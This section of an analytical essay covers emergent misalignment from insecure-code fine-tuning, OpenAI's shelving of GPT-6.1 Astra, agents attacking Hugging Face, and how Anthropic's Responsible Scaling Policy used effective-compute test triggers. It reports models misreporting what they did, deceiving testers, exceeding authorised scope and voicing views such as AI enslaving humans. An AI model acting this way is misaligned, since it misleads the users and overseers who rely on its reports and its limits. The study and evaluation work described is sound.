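### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none, while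 a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

They ran several comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code showed no similar change, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance as teaching material. So two models with the same pretraining could learn from the same programs and behave very differently.

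The 20 per cent rate probably overstates how often such a model misbehaves. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers picked their eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on their 48 preregistered questions was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts of their own. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both of two training runs. Three more models showed it in one of two runs. Smaller models can also show the effect. Betley and colleagues found it in a model with 32 billion parameters, and other researchers have produced it in even smaller ones with different data, such as bad medical advice.

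Researchers also disagree about how easy this misalignment is to prevent. Schreiber and Goldstein looked at seven training runs in which open models became misaligned. In five, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task and was not measurably more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. They conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping sooner. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would be enough, because the model they followed kept getting better at the task after its misalignment had begun to grow. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, the risk is manageable, but developers have to test the model's conduct throughout training, because its score on the coding task doesn't show when to stop.

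*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code in its fine-tuning data. On some individual questions, however, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it jumped suddenly at a threshold. Extrapolating from the average would have given wrong predictions for both kinds of question.

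### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, gives the company's reasons, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, gives much the same account, citing the New York Times.

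In OpenAI's tests of how the model behaved when carrying out tasks, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

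According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that kept more reliably to its limits. An average score for finished tasks would rise with persistence but might not show that the model kept to its limits less reliably.

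No loss forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra is public, so we can't tell from this case whether such a forecast would have been accurate. OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved in tests after training. The company apparently did not reject the model's pretraining. *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, an Asianet Newsable article that also relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. If one of those models passes the tests, any forecast of pretraining loss will apply equally to it and to the model that failed, because both will have the same pretraining.

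Outsiders have little basis for judging the decision because neither Rai nor Mint gives a rate for the deceptive or unauthorised behaviour, or says how many tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI presumably took the results seriously, since they led it to give up a planned launch, but nobody outside the company can tell how far the model fell short. There is more independent evidence about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

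When news of the shelving broke, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models because of an incident on 20 September. Mint reports that the incident involved a different model.

### Evidence before the next training run

Direct tests of a model's behavior can also miss failures. OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and gave users more control. The failures emerged because people were using the whole system for real work, which measuring a base model's loss does not involve.

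Deciding whether to start a training run is harder, because the system does not exist yet. A loss forecast would seem most useful at this stage. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after agents built on its models had attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

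Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that, before going ahead, it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to assess how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. These aims all concern how models behave or the measures that contain them, and they do not include forecasting the loss.

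These smaller runs resemble Froude's model tests more than a loss forecast does, because OpenAI can use them to measure the behavior it wants to know about in the large run. But OpenAI lacks Froude's reason for expecting the small version to behave like the large one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, someone who had tested only the models with fewer than 200 billion parameters would have found no consistent misalignment, and so no clear warning of what the same training did to the two larger models.

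## Safety rules that used effective compute as a trigger

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes a lot of staff time, and the model keeps changing while it trains, so a developer has to decide how often to test. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect in September of that year, committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a training run. The company also promised tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

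The policy concerned catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic would pause training if a test suggested that a model was close to level 3 before the security measures for that level were ready.

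### How to calculate effective compute

Anthropic defined a model's effective compute as, roughly, how much compute a developer would have needed to produce it with no improvements in technique. It planned to measure this by tracking how capabilities scale, using a metric such as the cross-entropy loss on a test set. Loss was only an example, so the rule did not strictly depend on it. The same page of the policy links to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws and to a paper by Ganguli and colleagues warning that abilities can jump while the loss falls smoothly, so Anthropic evidently knew of this difficulty when it wrote the rule.

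To turn a loss into effective compute, a developer can run a scaling law backwards. If the old recipe follows L(C) = aC^b + c, a new model with loss L has an effective compute of

C_eff = [(L − c)/a]^(1/b)

On the first section's invented curve, where a is 1.5, b is −0.1 and c is 1.7, a model trained with 100 units of compute has a loss of 2.646. Suppose this is the last model the developer tested. The developer then finds an algorithm that reaches any given loss with half the compute, and trains a new model on 200 units. Its loss is 2.524, so its effective compute is (0.824/1.5)^(−10), or about 400 units. Effective compute has risen fourfold, although raw compute has only doubled, so a test is due.

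An accurate scaling law is useful here because a fourfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss only slightly. On this curve, going from 10,000 to 40,000 units lowers it by 0.08 nats. On a curve without the irreducible loss, which fits the small models in the example almost as well, the same improvement would correspond to a 2.3-fold rise. A developer who used that curve would not test again until the true rise was about elevenfold. The developer would probably notice such a bad fit, since the curve already misses the loss of the 10,000-unit model by 0.11 nats, but smaller errors would be harder to spot.

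Effective compute also treats extra computation and better methods as interchangeable. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results support this only when the training data stay the same. A developer could therefore make a model much better at biology by adding many biology papers to its training data, with little change in its effective compute.

### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic wanted a warning before it trained a model with a dangerous ability. It therefore aimed to make its tests give that warning at a lower level of ability, with a safety buffer of sixfold in effective compute between that level and the dangerous one.

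Suppose a model scores just too low to set off the warning. Its next test comes after its effective compute has risen fourfold, and by then it should set off the warning. Anthropic would expect the model to become dangerous only after effective compute rises by another 50%, so training can continue while staff finish the tests.

If the warning went off and the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic could activate it and continue. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If it concluded the tests were too cautious, it could write new ones. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and its senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

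Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do, and that a half-trained model might do worse on tests because it had not yet been through some stages of fine-tuning. Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the new model's abilities, including the chance that it would reach the next level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and were "not hard commitments".

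### When an ability grows faster than expected

The buffer works only if effective compute is a good guide to how fast the dangerous ability grows. Suppose a model's score on a set of laboratory tasks normally rises by 10 percentage points each time effective compute doubles. The developer sets the warning at 20 per cent and considers 46 per cent dangerous, which gives a buffer of about sixfold. The last model it tested scored 19 per cent. The table shows what happens next if the score rises at the expected rate, and if it rises twice as fast:

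| Effective compute since last test | Score at expected rate | Score at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 19% | 19% |
| 2 times | 29% | 39% |
| 4 times | 39% | 59% |
| 6 times | 45% | 71% |

If the model's ability improves at the expected rate, a test after a fourfold increase in effective compute gives a warning in time. If it improves twice as fast, the model passes the dangerous level when effective compute has grown to about 2.5 times its starting value, well before the next test. The loss and the effective compute could be the same in both cases if the tasks depend on a tiny share of the tokens in the test set.

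The three-month rule would not help much, because in a four-month run at a steady pace, the last fourfold rise takes three months. Testing after every doubling would catch the problem at 39 per cent, and Anthropic thought higher safety levels might need tests that often.

An ability is harder to catch if it stays at the level of guessing until the loss passes some threshold, as mathematics did in the experiments by Du and colleagues. Even frequent testing would not reveal the jump in advance. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be easier than the dangerous task itself, which helps if the easier skills appear first.

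### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

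Anthropic judged the risk from this to be minimal "at present" because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. So the figure of six looked exact, but the company had no reliable way to measure it. Its reassurance also assumed that abilities would keep improving smoothly, though the buffer is most needed when they change abruptly.

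The new version of the policy kept the fourfold trigger, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. According to the change log in the February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the interval was extended because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The buffer was dropped because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for Anthropic to determine how large it should be. Anthropic would instead informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect test results, and argue in each case that a model was far enough below the dangerous level.

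### A new definition and some new uses

By May 2025, Anthropic had also moved its definition of effective compute away from general loss. Under that month's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a K-fold rise means that a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks by as much as multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K would have improved it. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mixture of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure altogether.

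This definition fits its purpose better, because a large improvement in science counts for more when the mixture contains more science. It still covers only pretraining. Anthropic counted later improvements in months because it had no better measure, so six months counted the same whether the gains were small or large.

The same edition used effective compute in three ways:

- If a model was less than fourfold above the last one that Anthropic had tested fully, and fewer than six months of improvements had built up, it needed no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could still order a full test.
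- If a model came out just below a dangerous level, the officer could limit further training to a rise of less than fourfold.
- If a model needed stronger security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would not train another with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as an equal or higher effective compute.

The third use relies most heavily on effective compute, because it replaces a direct measurement of the ability. Suppose model A needs stronger security because of what it can do in biology. Model B is still in training and has 80 per cent of A's effective compute, measured mainly on code and physics, but its training data includes far more biology. Under this rule, B could continue training even if it was already more dangerous than A. The rule is more reasonable when the two models are trained on similar data.

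### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the fourfold trigger disappeared from its main text. The rule changed as follows:

| Version | What prompts a test or a report | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Test at a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold |
| October 2024 | Full test at a fourfold rise, or after six months of later improvements | No fixed size |
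| February 2026 | Risk report every three to six months, and a separate discussion of any released model that is "significantly more capable" | No fixed size |
| July 2026 | As in February, with more detailed rules for the separate analysis | No fixed size |

A risk report covers the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and Anthropic's reasons for believing that the benefits justify the risks. The report contains much more than a test result, but the new rules set a schedule for publishing reports, not for testing models. They also give no number for "significantly more capable", so someone at Anthropic has to judge each case.

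Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. It no longer wanted to promise safeguards regardless of what competitors did, because the least careful developers would then determine how fast the field moved. It also says that it could not specify far in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. Only the point about evaluations is directly relevant to a numerical trigger. Anthropic does not discuss the fourfold rule in the policy, and refers readers to a separate post for its full reasoning.

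Judging each case individually has its own problems. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A trigger set at a fixed multiple of effective compute would not have settled the question either, but it would have made the assessment harder to delay.

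A footnote to the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses a related measure to describe the speed of progress. If compute and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and the scaleup would be 81-fold. Anthropic uses the example to explain when it would conclude that AI was dramatically speeding up AI research, a threshold that it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

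These illustrative figures also show the weakness of a calendar-based schedule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it rises threefold in six months, which is within the old trigger, but at 81-fold a year it rises ninefold, which is more than the whole of the old buffer. Anthropic would then depend on noticing before the next scheduled report that a new model was significantly more capable.

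### Forecasts as a condition for training

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a larger role for forecasts, under a regulator modelled on the US agency that certifies aircraft designs. Developers would need the regulator's permission before they started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

That threshold counts raw compute. With the algorithm from the earlier example, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as good as one that previously took 1.2 × 10²⁶, but would fall below the threshold. The proposal allows the regulator to include models that are slightly below it or have unusual designs, and lists among its main challenges that the threshold may be inadequate.

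To get permission, the developer would predict the model's performance, such as its benchmark scores, at various checkpoints during training, with a tolerance range for each prediction. The developer could forecast the loss with a scaling law and then use the results of Du and colleagues to estimate the model's abilities from that loss. *Certified Safe* acknowledges in a footnote that this method may miss future emergent abilities.

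The regulator would check the developer's reasoning and use the predictions to decide what safety and security measures the training run needed. These measures would include a buffer in case the model's abilities were somewhat greater than expected. The proposal takes this idea from Anthropic's policy, and notes that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework contained a similar but less explicit promise.

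Suppose the developer predicts that the model will score 40 to 50 per cent on a hacking test a third of the way through training, and it scores 65. The developer would have to revise its later predictions, and the regulator could demand better security. The regulator could stop the run in an extreme case, such as when the model matched the best existing ones at that stage and still had much room to improve.

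The scheme gives developers a reason to predict accurately. If they predict too high, they pay for security they don't need, and if too low, they risk a pause. A developer could try to avoid both outcomes by giving a very wide range, such as 20 to 90 per cent, which would almost never be wrong. Under the proposal, developers can give wide ranges for especially novel models but are expected to refine them during training.

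In this scheme, the forecast determines both when the developer has to test the model and how well it has to protect the model from the start. If the model gains an ability that nobody predicted, its security may be too weak until the developer discovers the ability at the next checkpoint. Even if the forecast were accurate, the developer would have to run separate experiments after training and show that the model met every safety requirement before releasing it. No regulator has tried the scheme, so there is no evidence yet of how well developers could meet the tolerance ranges.

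### Deciding when to test

A scaling measure can meet a lower standard when it is used to schedule a test than when it is used as evidence that a model is safe. If it triggers a test too early, the developer loses some staff time, and the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from the test. The developer doesn't have to show that a given loss is much more likely for a harmless model than for a dangerous one, which a high score on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of evidential support would require.

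Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a model below both limits normally needed no further testing, so a small rise in effective compute was the main evidence that it was not much more dangerous than the last model Anthropic had tested. That claim is more modest than saying the model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic had tested the earlier model directly, and the new one had less than four times its effective compute, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 10,000 in compute. The claim is least reliable when an ability changes abruptly, because then even a model with similar effective compute is a poor guide.

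Quick tests of the ability itself can narrow the gap. Anthropic's first policy allowed for testing in stages, starting with a simple multiple-choice test and moving to a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. *Certified Safe* suggests running the cheapest tests very often and the full set at regular intervals. In the earlier example of the fast-growing ability, a short automated test after every 1.2-fold rise in effective compute would have found a score of 24 per cent at the first check, already above the warning level. Short tests work best for knowledge and simple exercises. When testing an ability requires long trials with human volunteers, a developer still needs a rule for when to start them, and a compute trigger at least limits how long the developer can wait.
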